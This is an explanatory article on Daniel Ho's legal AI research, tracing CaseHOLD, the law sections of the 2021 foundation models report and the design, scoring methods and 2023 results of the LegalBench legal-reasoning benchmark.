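# Daniel E. Ho, LegalBench and the Measurement of Legal Reasoning in Language Models

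## Daniel Ho and the legal sections of the 2021 foundation models report

Daniel E. Ho is a professor of law and political science at Stanford University and one of the researchers behind LegalBench, a 2023 collection of 162 tests of legal reasoning for AI systems. His Stanford Law School biography, *Daniel E. Ho*, also lists a courtesy professorship in computer science, a senior fellowship at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) and the directorship of the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which runs data-science projects with public bodies such as the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). He has served on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the White House. Much of his research measures how courts and agencies perform. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) studied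 a programme at the Board of Veterans' Appeals in which staff attorneys checked a random 5 to 10 per cent of judges' draft opinions for legal error. Using data on nearly 600,000 cases, they found that the checks had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. Internal records suggested that this was because meeting the board's own measure of "accuracy" conflicted with correcting errors. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), including Ho, found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it selected returns without regard to race.

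This work came to include AI through the study of government agencies. In *Government by Algorithm*, Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) examined 142 federal departments and agencies and found that 45 per cent had experimented with AI. They proposed that agencies "benchmark" their tools, using the word differently from AI researchers. Agencies would set aside a random sample of cases for people to decide, which would expose an algorithm that had gone wrong or officials who deferred to it too readily.

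### Models, prompts and benchmarks

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to a written instruction, or prompt. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts the next word of a passage, or a word that the developers have blanked out, and a training procedure adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the error. This stage needs no human labels because the correct words are already in the text. Developers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on labelled examples of a specific task. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Their examples included Google's BERT (2018) and OpenAI's far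 larger GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They chose "foundation" partly as a warning, since every system built on such a model inherits its flaws.

GPT-3 made few-shot prompting practical as a less demanding way to adapt a model. The user puts an instruction and a handful of solved examples into the prompt, then poses a new problem of the same kind. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the parameters don't change and the examples only show the model which pattern to continue. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, compared prompts with no examples, one example, and as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the model's score rose from 81.5 with no examples to 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several.

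In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers and a scoring rule. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with the anecdotal method, in which someone asks a model a few questions and forms an impression. Benchmarks are more robust, but the same paper observes that researchers tend to report a score as if it were the ability itself. The link between the two is called construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, defines as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about what the test is meant to measure. When validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading, which is much the same problem the veterans' board had with its accuracy figure.

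### CaseHOLD: a benchmark of legal holdings

Ho had worked on a legal benchmark two years before LegalBench. In *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021), Lucia Zheng, Neel Guha, Brandon Anderson, Peter Henderson and Ho examined why earlier studies had found small gains or none from pretraining on legal text. Lawyers regard legal language as distinct, so a model pretrained on it ought to beat one pretrained on books and Wikipedia. The team suspected that the problem was the tests, which were either too easy or too unlike the legal text in the pretraining data.

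They therefore built CaseHOLD, a set of 53,137 multiple-choice questions about holdings. A holding is the governing rule that emerges when a court applies the law to particular facts, and it is the part of a decision that later litigants can rely on. American judges often follow a citation with a short parenthesis that begins "holding that". The team extracted these parentheses from court decisions in the Harvard Law Library's collection, left a gap in the judge's text, and asked models to pick the missing holding from five candidates. The wrong answers are real holdings from elsewhere, which software selected for their similar wording, up to a limit that kept the questions answerable. In the paper's example, a court considers whether unauthorised use of the restaurant name Del Monico's confused consumers, then cites a case involving a company called CommScope. The correct holding concerns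 a defendant who registered a confusingly similar corporate name, while one of the wrong answers concerns a failure to buy insurance under a contract.

This design saved a lot of money because judges had already written the answers. Casetext, a legal research company, had paid attorneys to label the sentences in an older dataset, Overruling, by whether they overrule an earlier case. Zheng and colleagues point out that a company is unlikely to pay for such labels unless it expects a machine to succeed at the task, so the datasets available to researchers may lean towards problems that are already solvable.

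The team compared several versions of BERT on CaseHOLD, on Overruling and on Terms of Service, which asks whether a clause in an online consumer contract is potentially unfair. They gave one version twice the usual pretraining on general text, to check whether extra training alone explained any gain. Legal-BERT got its extra training on American court decisions. They trained Custom Legal-BERT only on court decisions and gave it a legal vocabulary. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

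| Task | Simple baseline | BERT | BERT, double training | Legal-BERT | Custom Legal-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overruling | 0.910 | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.974 |
| Terms of Service | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.787 |
| CaseHOLD | 0.399 | 0.613 | 0.623 | 0.680 | 0.695 |

Legal pretraining could add little on Overruling, since judges who overrule a case tend to say so explicitly. On Terms of Service, more general text helped about as much as legal text, probably because court decisions contain little of the language of online contracts. Custom Legal-BERT beat the BERT with double training by 7.2 points on CaseHOLD, which was both hard and similar to the pretraining text. When the team fine-tuned on a single labeled CaseHOLD example, Legal-BERT led by 17.6 points, and the lead shrank as they added examples. They recommended legal pretraining when a task is difficult, resembles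 the pretraining text and has few labels.

It is less clear what the models had learned. Legal-BERT led by about six points with longer passages, and still led by about four when given only the first five words of each passage. Zheng and colleagues concede that the gain may come mainly from a key word, such as the name of a case, and they suggest rewording the holdings in future versions to separate memory from understanding. A law student reached an accuracy of 0.94 on a pilot version of the test, well above the models' F1 scores, although the two measures are not strictly comparable.

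### What the report expected of models in legal work

More than a hundred authors contributed to the foundation models report later that year, and each part has its own byline. Section 3.2, "Law", is by Peter Henderson, Lucia Zheng, Jenny Hong, Neel Guha, Mark Krass, Julian Nyarko and Ho. Four of these seven had worked on CaseHOLD.

The section opens with the cost of legal help in the United States. The country has over 1.3 million lawyers, yet roughly 86 per cent of low-income people with civil legal problems report inadequate help or none. In 2007, 73 per cent of county-based public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum caseload per attorney. The section's seven authors thought that foundation models could lower costs at almost every stage of a lawsuit. A model might identify the legal issue in a client's plain account of a problem, review a contract before a dispute reached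 court, sort documents that one side must give the other, or help draft a brief, a party's written argument to the judge. Public defenders might use one to catch procedural errors, and agencies to analyse public comments on proposed rules. They were warier of risk scores in charging and parole decisions, where bias in the language data could do serious harm.

Their argument for foundation models over older machine learning rests largely on the cost of labeling data. A conventional system needs many examples labeled by a competent person, and in law that person is often an attorney who may charge hundreds of dollars an hour. Confidentiality can also prevent the owners of legal data from pooling it. A model that learns a task from a few examples would avoid much of this expense. The CaseHOLD results support part of the argument, since pretraining helped most where labels were scarcest, but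 a model that starts out weak can improve greatly and still perform poorly.

The section uses the automatic drafting of a legal brief to show what models still lacked. A model would have to handle very long documents, since a brief to the Supreme Court can run to 15,000 words and trial records are longer still. It would have to find the relevant decisions and leave out those that later courts had overruled. It would have to avoid inventing facts, because an attorney can face sanctions for false statements. Most importantly, it would have to apply a rule to a new situation. In a 2020 experiment on the US tax code by Holzenberger and colleagues, which the section cites, experts wrote the rules as a logic program that computed tax liability perfectly, while BERT could not apply them even after pretraining on legal text.

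The section's most concrete example is an exchange with GPT-3 about liquidated damages, a sum that the parties to a contract agree on in advance as compensation for a breach. American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum so high that it amounts to punishment. When the authors asked for the rule, GPT-3 stated it correctly. They then described a contract for the sale of a Toyota Corolla under which the party delivering the car would owe one million dollars if it arrived late, and GPT-3 awarded the full million. Finally, they included the rule in the question and described the amount as exorbitant. GPT-3 awarded the money again, on the ground that the parties had set the price themselves.

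This is thin evidence, an anecdote rather than a benchmark, because it covers only one model, one contract and three questions. However, it does separate knowing a rule from being able to use it. A lawyer who tested only whether GPT-3 knew the rule would have greatly overestimated the model.

These findings concern the models of 2021, when the report described few-shot learning as being in its infancy. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that later chat models follow a plain request without lengthy examples. Legal research tools have improved too. Stanford RegLab (2025) found that leading models using STARA, its system for searching statutes, were up to three times more accurate on complex statutory research than a general-purpose AI system. Ho and RegLab colleagues also used AI to scan 500 million words of state statutes for reporting requirements, commissions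 and fees, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. Invented facts remain a problem for the legal profession. In Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), Ho put the number of legal cases involving hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, at over 1,700.

### How the law bears on the models

After the discussion of how models might be used in law, Section 5.4, "Legality", covers how US law might affect the models themselves. Guha, Henderson, Zheng, Krass and Ho wrote the section, which mostly identifies open questions.

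Several of these concern training data. Developers collect much of their text from the web, which websites' terms of service and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may restrict. The Act makes it a crime to access a server "without authorization", and courts disagreed about how far that prohibition reached. Much of the text is also under copyright, so developers would need an exception such as fair use. Some scholars expected the outcome to depend on whether courts considered training transformative, meaning that it adds something new, with a further purpose, and does not substitute for the original work. The section's example is GitHub Copilot, a new tool that wrote code using a model trained on code that other programmers had published. A developer could argue that Copilot put the old code to a new purpose, and a programmer could reply that its output replaced the need for the original. If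 privacy law gives a person the right to have data deleted, a developer may also have to find a way to remove that data from a model that has already learned from it.

The report predicted that courts would treat physical harm, such as harm from a self-driving car, under ordinary tort law (the law of civil wrongs). It left open how responsibility would be divided among the user, the application's developer and the underlying model's provider. A model that sorted job or loan applicants in ways that tracked race or gender could prompt civil rights claims, and a government agency that relied on a model to take away someone's liberty or property would face due process claims.

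The section ends with the legal protection of model outputs. It was unclear whether the First Amendment covers machine-generated speech. Copyright law did not recognise a computer program as an author, but some scholars argued that the program's creator and its user might each have a claim to authorship, depending on the circumstances. Parts of this agenda are still disputed. According to Stanford HAI, a 2026 special feature of *PNAS*, which Ho co-edited, includes papers on licensing copyrighted works for training and on whether regulation should target AI developers or deployers.

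### The needs that a benchmark could meet

A benchmark cannot answer most of the questions in "Legality". For example, a model's test score would not help a court decide whether training is fair use. The exception is the question of how to assess safety in sensitive fields. The section calls for standardised ways to do this, and a common test would be of some use.

The needs described in "Law" are a better fit. Lawyers could turn the Corolla exchange into a proper experiment by writing many such questions, covering many rules and sets of facts, and marking knowledge of the rule separately from its application. "Law" also calls for larger legal datasets and criticizes many existing ones as small, closed to the public or limited to tasks that older methods had already solved. Few-shot prompting makes such a collection easier to build, because lawyers need to supply only a few examples for the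 prompt and an answer key for the test, instead of thousands of training labels. LegalBench later took this approach.

Other needs are harder to meet this way. Short questions with fixed answers reveal little about whether a model can sustain an argument over 15,000 words. A benchmark drawn from published opinions also has a bias that the seven authors noticed in legal data generally. Only a fraction of disputes end in an opinion, and the records of more typical disputes may sit in the files of the largest law firms.

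## How lawyers and computer scientists built LegalBench

LegalBench began in September 2022 as a short paper by four Stanford researchers, Neel Guha, Daniel Ho, Julian Nyarko and Christopher Ré. Ho and Nyarko worked at the law school and Ré in computer science, while Guha belonged to both. Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) asked whether a person could guide a foundation model through legal reasoning tasks using only written instructions and a few solved examples. They thought no existing benchmark could answer this. Legal benchmarks such as CaseHOLD suited models like BERT that need a lot of labelled training data, and the benchmarks for larger models left out law's specialised knowledge and vocabulary. The four wanted a benchmark to show which types of legal reasoning, if any, a model can perform and which ways of prompting it work for law.

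### The prototype and the call for tasks

The paper came with 44 tasks in eight families. The largest family had 32 tasks, which used an existing dataset of annotated contracts called CUAD. In each, the model had to decide whether a clause was of a particular type. Another family had six tasks on diversity jurisdiction, the rule that lets federal courts hear certain disputes between citizens of different US states. The other families had one task each. In one, the model had to decide whether a piece of evidence was hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. In another, it had to decide whether a state statute let ordinary people sue to enforce their rights. The researchers tried the tasks on five models, mainly to illustrate what a larger collection could reveal.

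Guha and colleagues kept the tasks small so that any legal professional could build one "in a matter of hours". The hearsay test had 95 questions, and the one on personal jurisdiction (a court's power over a particular defendant) had 50. Anyone with relevant expertise could submit a task with at least 50 samples through the project's website. In return, the team promised to run new models on the collection and, once it had grown enough, to write a paper with everyone who had contributed. Lawyers would choose tasks that measured something meaningful, and computer scientists would work out how to apply and evaluate the models.

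Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2024) explain in *Building GenAI Benchmarks*, a book chapter by the same four researchers, that cost was a large part of the reason for this design. An online crowdworker costs $15 to $30 an hour, whereas a lawyer can charge clients more than $1,000. LegalBench relied on many experts who each did a small amount of work, which few-shot prompting made feasible, whereas CaseHOLD reused judges' own words.

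### What the project set out to do

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) presented 162 tasks from 36 sources and had 40 authors. Guha and colleagues objected that earlier researchers had mostly tested large models on law with professional exams such as the Uniform Bar Exam, which don't always resemble the work people want a model to do. They also objected that benchmark builders used "legal reasoning" for any task involving legal text, while lawyers use it for many different skills. A law firm would therefore struggle to relate a model's high score on "legal reasoning" to any work it gives junior lawyers.

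The remedy was to have lawyers choose the tasks and to sort them into categories lawyers already use. The authors hoped that practitioners would use the results to decide where a model fits into their work, and that legal scholars would learn which documents a model could label for their research. They also wanted to attract AI researchers with no legal training, so each task comes with a standard prompt and an explanation of how a person performs it and why it matters in law.

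Both papers state that the project does not address whether AI *should* replace lawyers. The 2022 paper adds that models might "augment, educate, or assist attorneys, not replace them". The 2023 paper drops that phrase and describes the benchmark as evidence for "relevant stakeholders and affected communities". The later wording is easier to defend, because a test can show how often a model classifies a contract clause correctly but not who should do the work.

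### IRAC and the six types of reasoning

American lawyers often describe legal reasoning as four steps with the acronym IRAC: issue, rule, application and conclusion. Both papers illustrate the steps with a fictional lawsuit in which a woman named Amy sues a manufacturer, BusinessMart, in federal court on the basis of diversity jurisdiction. BusinessMart sells most of its goods in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. A corporation counts as a citizen of the state where it has its principal place of business, so the court needs to know which state that is.

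This question is the issue. The rule comes from *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court held that a corporation's principal place of business is where its high-level officers direct, control and coordinate its activities. To apply the rule, a lawyer picks out the relevant facts. The chief executive and the board are high-level officers, and they work at the headquarters in California. The Texas sales and the Florida factory don't affect the answer. The lawyer concludes that BusinessMart's principal place of business is California.

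Lawyers also do a lot of work that doesn't follow these steps, such as identifying what a contract clause does. In 2022 the team grouped all such work as "classification". Guha and colleagues later divided it into interpretation, which concerns the meaning of a legal text, and rhetorical-understanding, which concerns how a legal argument works. With the four IRAC steps, that makes six types.

| Type of reasoning | What the model must do | Example | Tasks |
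|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | Decide whether some facts raise a legal question or involve an area of law | Does a post on a legal advice forum concern public benefits? | 17 |
| Rule-recall | State a legal rule, or decide whether it exists in a given place | What are the four requirements for class certification in federal court? | 5 |
| Rule-conclusion | Give the outcome of a rule for some facts | Does the Uniform Commercial Code or the common law govern Alice's sale of her bicycle to Bob? | 12 |
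| Rule-application | Explain how the rule leads to that outcome | Explain the answer about the bicycle | the same 12 |
| Interpretation | Extract information from a legal text, answer a question about it or classify it | Does a clause let one company audit the other's books? | 118 |
| Rhetorical-understanding | Identify the function or a property of a passage of legal argument | Does a sentence from a judicial opinion define a term? | 10 |

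These counts come from the paper's itemised description of the tasks. They add up to 162 because rule-conclusion and rule-application use the same 12 tasks. A shorter overview in the paper gives slightly different figures that do not add up.

In the bicycle task, the prompt includes the rule that the Code governs sales of goods and the common law governs contracts for services and real estate, so a wrong answer can't be due to the model failing to recall the rule. The Corolla exchange in the 2021 report involved the same difference between knowing a rule and using it. LegalBench tests the two abilities in separate tasks, with many questions for each.

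LegalBench uses IRAC only to sort tasks. A law student in an exam has to apply all four steps to one set of facts, while each LegalBench task tests a single type of reasoning. The sorting takes judgment, and the 2022 paper warned that people might disagree about it. That paper classified the task on whether a statute lets individuals sue as application and conclusion, but the 2023 paper lists it under interpretation.

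Issue-spotting changed the most between the two versions. The prototype had one such task, offered only as an illustration, in which the model read facts from three of the other tasks and named the rule that each set of facts concerned. The 2023 list has 16 tasks based on posts to Reddit's legal advice forum, on subjects from divorce to immigration, and one on whether a bill before a legislature has legal implications for a particular company. The forum tasks closely match a use Ho and his co-authors had proposed in 2021, which was to find the legal issue in a client's plain account of a problem.

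### Three sources of tasks

Many LegalBench tasks adapt datasets that other researchers had published. One of these, CUAD, consists of 500 contracts, some more than a hundred pages long, in which annotators had marked up to 41 types of clause. It was built to test whether a model could find the relevant passages in a long document. The LegalBench team made a yes-or-no task from each of 38 clause types. They mixed clauses of that type with an equal number of random clauses of other types and asked the model whether each one matched, using the question that CUAD's annotators had worked from. The clauses fit in a short prompt, but the model no longer has to search through a long contract, which was one of the main difficulties of the original.

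A second group of tasks comes from datasets that legal scholars had coded by hand for their own research and never released. Adam Chilton and Galit Sarfaty, for example, published a 2017 article on the limits of laws that make companies disclose information about their supply chains. In the ten LegalBench tasks built from their data, a model is given a company's disclosure, typically a page or two long, and must determine whether it covers a particular subject, such as audits or training.

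The team also created new tasks for the benchmark. In one of them, Abercrombie, named after a 1976 trademark case, a model must judge how distinctive a name is for a product. Courts recognise five categories. "Salt" is generic for packaged sodium chloride, "Sharp" is descriptive for a television, and "Greyhound" is suggestive for a bus service because greyhounds are fast. "Apple" is arbitrary for a software company, and an invented word is fanciful. The team wrote about 20 examples for each category, drawing on exercises in legal textbooks and choosing cases with a definite answer. They set aside one example from each category for the prompt and kept 95 for the test. They included the task because a student of intellectual property law would find it easy, which makes it a convenient measure of a model's progress. They don't expect any lawyer to need AI for it.

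Two other new tasks test whether a model can match a legal statement to the case that supports it. The team collected 55 sentences from federal appeals court opinions published after 1 January 2023, assuming that most models of the time had not been trained on them. Every sentence quoted an earlier case and cited only that one, which made it easier to tell when a model's answer was wrong. In one task, the model must name the case. In the other, it is given either the correct case or one chosen at random and must classify whether the case supports the sentence.

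The project's home page, *A collaboratively built large language model benchmark for legal reasoning*, explains that contributors offered tasks they considered either "interesting" or "useful". An interesting task, such as Abercrombie, requires a type of reasoning that the contributor thought worth measuring. A useful task resembles a job that someone might give to a model. In one useful task, the model has to recognise a loan provision called a "J.Crew blocker" among other clauses. Lenders now use this provision to prevent borrowers from doing what the retailer J.Crew did in 2016, when it moved valuable intellectual property into a subsidiary and borrowed against it there, out of reach of its existing lenders.

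Guha and colleagues report that they vetted submissions for legal correctness and "task validity". They do not describe the procedure further, so it's unclear who checked each task or how many submissions the team rejected. Contributors became authors of the paper, as promised in 2022. This was a sensible incentive for academics, who need publications more than a small fee, and it made contributors publicly answerable for the result.

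### How much of LegalBench did lawyers craft by hand?

The abstract of the 2023 paper describes the tasks as "designed and hand-crafted by legal professionals". The introduction more accurately describes a mix of restructured datasets and hand-crafted ones. By the paper's classification, 101 of the 162 tasks come from previously published datasets. Of these, 86 tasks, more than half the benchmark, come from three collections about contracts: CUAD with 38 tasks, MAUD (on merger agreements) with 34, and ContractNLI (which tests whether a contract excerpt supports a given statement) with 14.

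Legal experts worked on much of this material, but mostly for other projects. According to Guha and colleagues, CUAD contains 13,000 expert annotations by volunteers for the Atticus Project. Law students trained for 70 to 100 hours before annotating contracts, and supervising attorneys helped review their work. The Atticus Project conservatively estimated that the dataset would otherwise have cost more than $2 million. The MAUD paper's title also describes that dataset as "expert-annotated". No one named as an author on the CUAD, MAUD or ContractNLI papers is among LegalBench's 40 authors. Guha and colleagues credit them through citations and, on LegalBench's home page, ask users to cite the source datasets as well as the benchmark.

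The paper groups the tasks into 36 families, only nine of which come from published datasets. It describes the other 27, which contain 61 tasks, as original creations of the project. One large dataset can yield dozens of tasks because each type of clause becomes a separate task, whereas a law professor who writes a hearsay test contributes only one. The phrase in the abstract therefore fits most of the families but not most of the tasks.

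Even the "original" tasks varied in how much work was done by hand. The team wrote the hearsay questions one at a time. For diversity jurisdiction, they wrote six templates and had software fill in the parties, their home states and the sums at stake. For a task on decisions of the Tax Court of Canada, the contributors first had ChatGPT classify the outcomes of appeals, then selected 250 excerpts and corrected the labels by hand. Most readers wouldn't take "hand-crafted" to include this method, though it is a reasonable way to save labour and the authors disclose it.

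The reuse of large datasets also made the benchmark bigger than the call for tasks implied. The team had suggested 50 to 100 samples per task, but only 28 tasks are that size, and the average is 563. Reuse also skewed the subject matter towards interpretation, which makes up 73 per cent of the tasks, so a simple average across all 162 would largely measure how well a model reads contracts and similar documents. Guha and colleagues attribute the skew to how common and commercially important such documents are. The 2024 chapter adds that legal datasets tend to reflect the interests of institutions that can afford to build them. Poorer people's legal problems are therefore likely to get less attention, although LegalBench's forum tasks are a partial exception.

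### The forty authors and Ho's part in the work

The author list suggests a broad collaboration centred on Stanford. In the version that Guha, Nyarko and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, 18 of the 40 authors give a Stanford affiliation. Another 16 come from other universities, mostly American law schools but also Toronto, York University in Canada and Télécom Paris. Five worked for companies, including Casetext, and one lists no affiliation. Some had expertise in the material. Nils Holzenberger, for instance, led the 2020 experiment on the US tax code, and two LegalBench tasks use its dataset.

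Ho is the second of four authors on the 2022 prototype and the third of 40 on the 2023 paper, after Guha and Nyarko. The 2023 paper lists the project's four founders first and the other 36 names almost exactly in alphabetical order by first name, so Ho's position is meaningful. The published version also puts an asterisk beside each founder's name, but its title page doesn't explain why. The draft submitted to the conference has the same order of names but no asterisks. In computer science, an asterisk often indicates equal contribution, which would fit the founders' role, but this is a guess.

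Ho is harder to connect with particular tasks. As a co-author of the prototype, he shares credit for its original tasks, 11 of which remain in the 2023 benchmark, including Abercrombie, hearsay and the six on diversity jurisdiction. The paper uses "we" to describe how these tasks were built and doesn't name the person who wrote the questions. Ho also co-wrote the CaseHOLD paper, one of nine earlier papers that LegalBench's home page cites as sources of data. However, LegalBench cites it for the Overruling task, whose labels came from Casetext, and doesn't include the CaseHOLD questions.

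Ho's lab also appears to have played a small part. The acknowledgements list the "Stanford Regulation and Governance Lab", presumably RegLab, among the places where the team presented early versions and received comments. Guha is the only person named in the paper as having a specific continuing job, which is to maintain the dataset and handle corrections. Neither the paper nor the LegalBench website breaks down the rest of the work by person, so there is no public basis for crediting Ho or any of the other three with the original idea, the choice of IRAC, the recruitment of contributors or the vetting of their tasks.

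## How LegalBench scores a model and what the scores show

Scoring most LegalBench tasks takes only a computer program and an answer key. The question about Alice's bicycle comes from a set of 100 short contracts, and the model must decide whether the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) or the common law applies to each. The prompt opens with the rule, which defines the goods that the UCC covers as movable, tangible things such as cars, apples and books. A few example contracts follow, each with the right answer. The prompt ends with the new contract, in which Alice agrees to sell Bob her bike for $50, and the words "Governed by:" for the model to complete.

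Guha and colleagues set the models to pick the most likely next word and discarded anything after the first line. A program compares the remaining text with the answer key, a method called exact match. If the correct answer is "UCC", for example, a model that outputs "common law" gets no point. This method takes little effort and doesn't depend on a grader's opinion, but a model can lose points for the form of its answer. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, averaged 3.9 per cent on the yes-or-no questions in issue-spotting, far worse than a coin flip. Guha and colleagues attribute this to its often producing blank spaces or random characters. Claude-1, an early model from Anthropic, needed its own version of the prompts, with markers around each example and a list of permitted answers, before the team could reliably identify its answers.

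The solved examples come from a small set of labelled samples supplied with each task, according to *Task organization*, a page on the project website run by Ré's research group, Hazy Research. Most prompts had eight examples or fewer. Some had none, because a long text such as a supply chain disclosure leaves little room in the prompt for another.

Other tasks need a looser method. For a task on the US tax code, the program accepts any figure within 10 per cent of the tax owed. When an answer has several parts, such as the names of everyone sued in a securities case, the score is F1, as in the CaseHOLD study. For open questions about legal rules, someone with legal training marks the answers by hand.

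### Balanced accuracy

Classification tasks, in which the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, make up most of the benchmark. In some of them one answer is much commoner than the others, and plain accuracy would reward a model for repeating it. Guha and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on each possible answer. If a task has K possible answers, n₁ questions for which the first answer is right, and c₁ of those that the model gets right, then:

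Balanced accuracy = (c₁/n₁ + c₂/n₂ + … + c_K/n_K) ÷ K

Suppose the right answer is "No" for 90 questions out of 100 and "Yes" for the other ten. A model that always answers "No" has an accuracy of 90 per cent. However, it gets 100 per cent of the "No" questions right and 0 per cent of the "Yes" questions, so its balanced accuracy is only 50 per cent. A more useful model might get 81 of the "No" questions and eight of the "Yes" questions right. Its accuracy would be slightly lower, at 89 per cent, but its balanced accuracy would be (90 + 80) ÷ 2, or 85 per cent.

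Random guessing scores about 50 per cent on a yes-or-no task but only 20 per cent on Abercrombie, the trademark task, which has five possible answers. A score of 55 per cent would therefore be respectable on Abercrombie but poor on a yes-or-no task.

### Grading an explanation

To test rule-application, the team told the model to explain its answers to the rule-conclusion questions. A grader with legal training then judged whether each explanation was correct and whether it contained analysis. A correct explanation doesn't misstate the rule, the facts or the outcome, and has no mistakes in logic or arithmetic. An explanation contains analysis if it draws the inferences that connect the facts to the outcome.

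Guha and colleagues illustrate this with three answers about the bike. The first is that the common law applies because it governs all goods. This misstates the rule, so the answer is incorrect. The second is that the UCC applies, with no mention that a bike is a good. Nothing in it is false, so it is correct, but it contains no analysis. The best answer is that the UCC applies because a bike is a good and the UCC governs all goods. An incorrect explanation also fails on analysis, so a model's analysis score cannot exceed its correctness score.

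The distinction mattered on this task. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 chose the right body of law every time, and all its explanations were correct, but only 47.8 per cent of them contained analysis. The newer GPT-4 scored 97.8 per cent for both correctness and analysis. On exact match alone, GPT-3.5 would have scored slightly higher, 100 per cent to 98.8.

A model can also reach the right outcome for a bad reason. In one question, Sophia from Nebraska sues Ava from Washington for $34,000. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that a federal court has no diversity jurisdiction, because the claim falls short of $75,000. But it added that the parties were not diverse because they came from different states, when coming from different states is what makes them diverse. Exact match would still score this answer as correct. In the hardest version of the task, with two plaintiffs, two defendants and several claims, GPT-3.5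 had a balanced accuracy of 77.3 per cent on the outcome, yet the grader found only 6.7 per cent of its explanations correct. The grader read just 30 explanations for each diversity task, but sampling error can't account for a gap that wide.

Hand grading is slow and depends on the grader. Guha and colleagues published an answer guide listing the inferences each question requires and the common mistakes, so others can check the marks or apply the same standard to new models. In describing their method, they don't report how often a second grader would have agreed with the first.

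### The results of 2023

In mid-2023 the team tested 20 models from 11 families. Three were the large commercial models GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-1. The other 17 were open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Google's Flan-T5-XXL was generally the strongest of these. The team graded explanations only for the commercial models, since the smaller ones could rarely produce them.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude-1 | Flan-T5-XXL |
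|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 82.9 | 60.9 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Rule-recall | 59.2 | 46.3 | 57.7 | 36.0 |
| Rule-conclusion | 89.9 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 63.3 |
| Interpretation | 75.2 | 72.6 | 67.4 | 64.4 |
| Rhetorical-understanding | 79.4 | 66.7 | 68.9 | 70.7 |
| Rule-application: correctness | 82.2 | 58.5 | 61.4 | not graded |
| Rule-application: analysis | 79.7 | 44.2 | 59.0 | not graded |

These models are now several generations old, so the table shows how models performed in 2023, not how those a lawyer could buy today would perform. GPT-4 led in every category, although Claude-1 came close on rule-recall and beat it on three of the five tasks, twice by less than a point. GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 were almost level on conclusions, but Claude-1 was much better at supplying analysis. Flan-T5-XXL, with only 11 billion parameters, beat both models on issue-spotting and rhetorical-understanding.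 Several other open models scored about 50 on issue-spotting, the score expected from guessing. One of them, Incite-7B-Base, gave the same answer to every question in nine of the 17 issue-spotting tasks.

In the 2022 pilot, the largest GPT-3 model scored highest of the five models tested, with 0.68 on the hearsay task and 0.42 on the Abercrombie task. Guha and colleagues reported these scores as F1 averaged over the possible answers, so they are not on the same scale as the later LegalBench scores.

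Each number in the table is an average over tasks that differ a lot in difficulty. GPT-4's 59.2 on rule-recall includes 78.3 on questions about judicial ethics in New York, 59.3 on yes-or-no questions about citizenship law around the world, which is not far above guessing, and 15.1 on naming the case that a judge would cite for a given sentence. GPT-4's 89.9 on conclusions depends a good deal on the choice of tasks. Six of the 12 concern diversity jurisdiction, and the model averaged 96.8 on those and 83.1 on the rest.

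The spread within interpretation was wider still. All three commercial models averaged at least 88 per cent on the 38 tasks that involve recognising a type of contract clause. On the merger agreement tasks, which have longer passages and multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 averaged 47.8 per cent. A law firm that reviews mergers would have learned little from the overall figure of 75.2 per cent. Guha and colleagues similarly advise people to assess models task by task.

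They also thank Casetext, which employed one of the authors, for "assistance with evaluating GPT-4", but don't explain what the assistance was. Exact-match scoring leaves little room for favouritism, but Casetext, as a legal AI company, had a stake in how well such models performed.

### Where GPT-4 went wrong on hearsay

Even the score for a single task can mislead. On the hearsay task, GPT-4 scored 83.8 and GPT-3.5 scored 69.2. The task's questions fall into five groups, each testing a different part of the hearsay rule, and LegalBench also reports accuracy for each group.

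| Type of evidence | Is it hearsay? | Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary out-of-court statement, offered to prove that it is true | Yes | 29 | 97% | 97% |
| Gesture that communicates something, such as pointing | Yes | 12 | 33% | 75% |
| Conduct that communicates nothing | No | 19 | 100% | 100% |
| Statement made in court | No | 14 | 57% | 93% |
| Statement offered for some purpose other than its truth | No | 20 | 25% | 45% |

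The percentages in these rows imply that GPT-4 got 37 of the 41 hearsay questions right (90.2 per cent) and 41 of the 53 others (77.4 per cent). The overall score is the average of those two figures, 83.8. Of GPT-4's 16 mistakes, 11 were in the last row.

That row contains the hardest idea in the rule. Suppose a shopper slips and sues the shop, and a witness remembers an employee calling out that the floor was wet. If the shop uses the remark to prove that the shopper was warned, the remark matters whether or not it was true, so it isn't hearsay. A model therefore has to work out why someone is offering the statement, not just whether the speaker was outside the courtroom.

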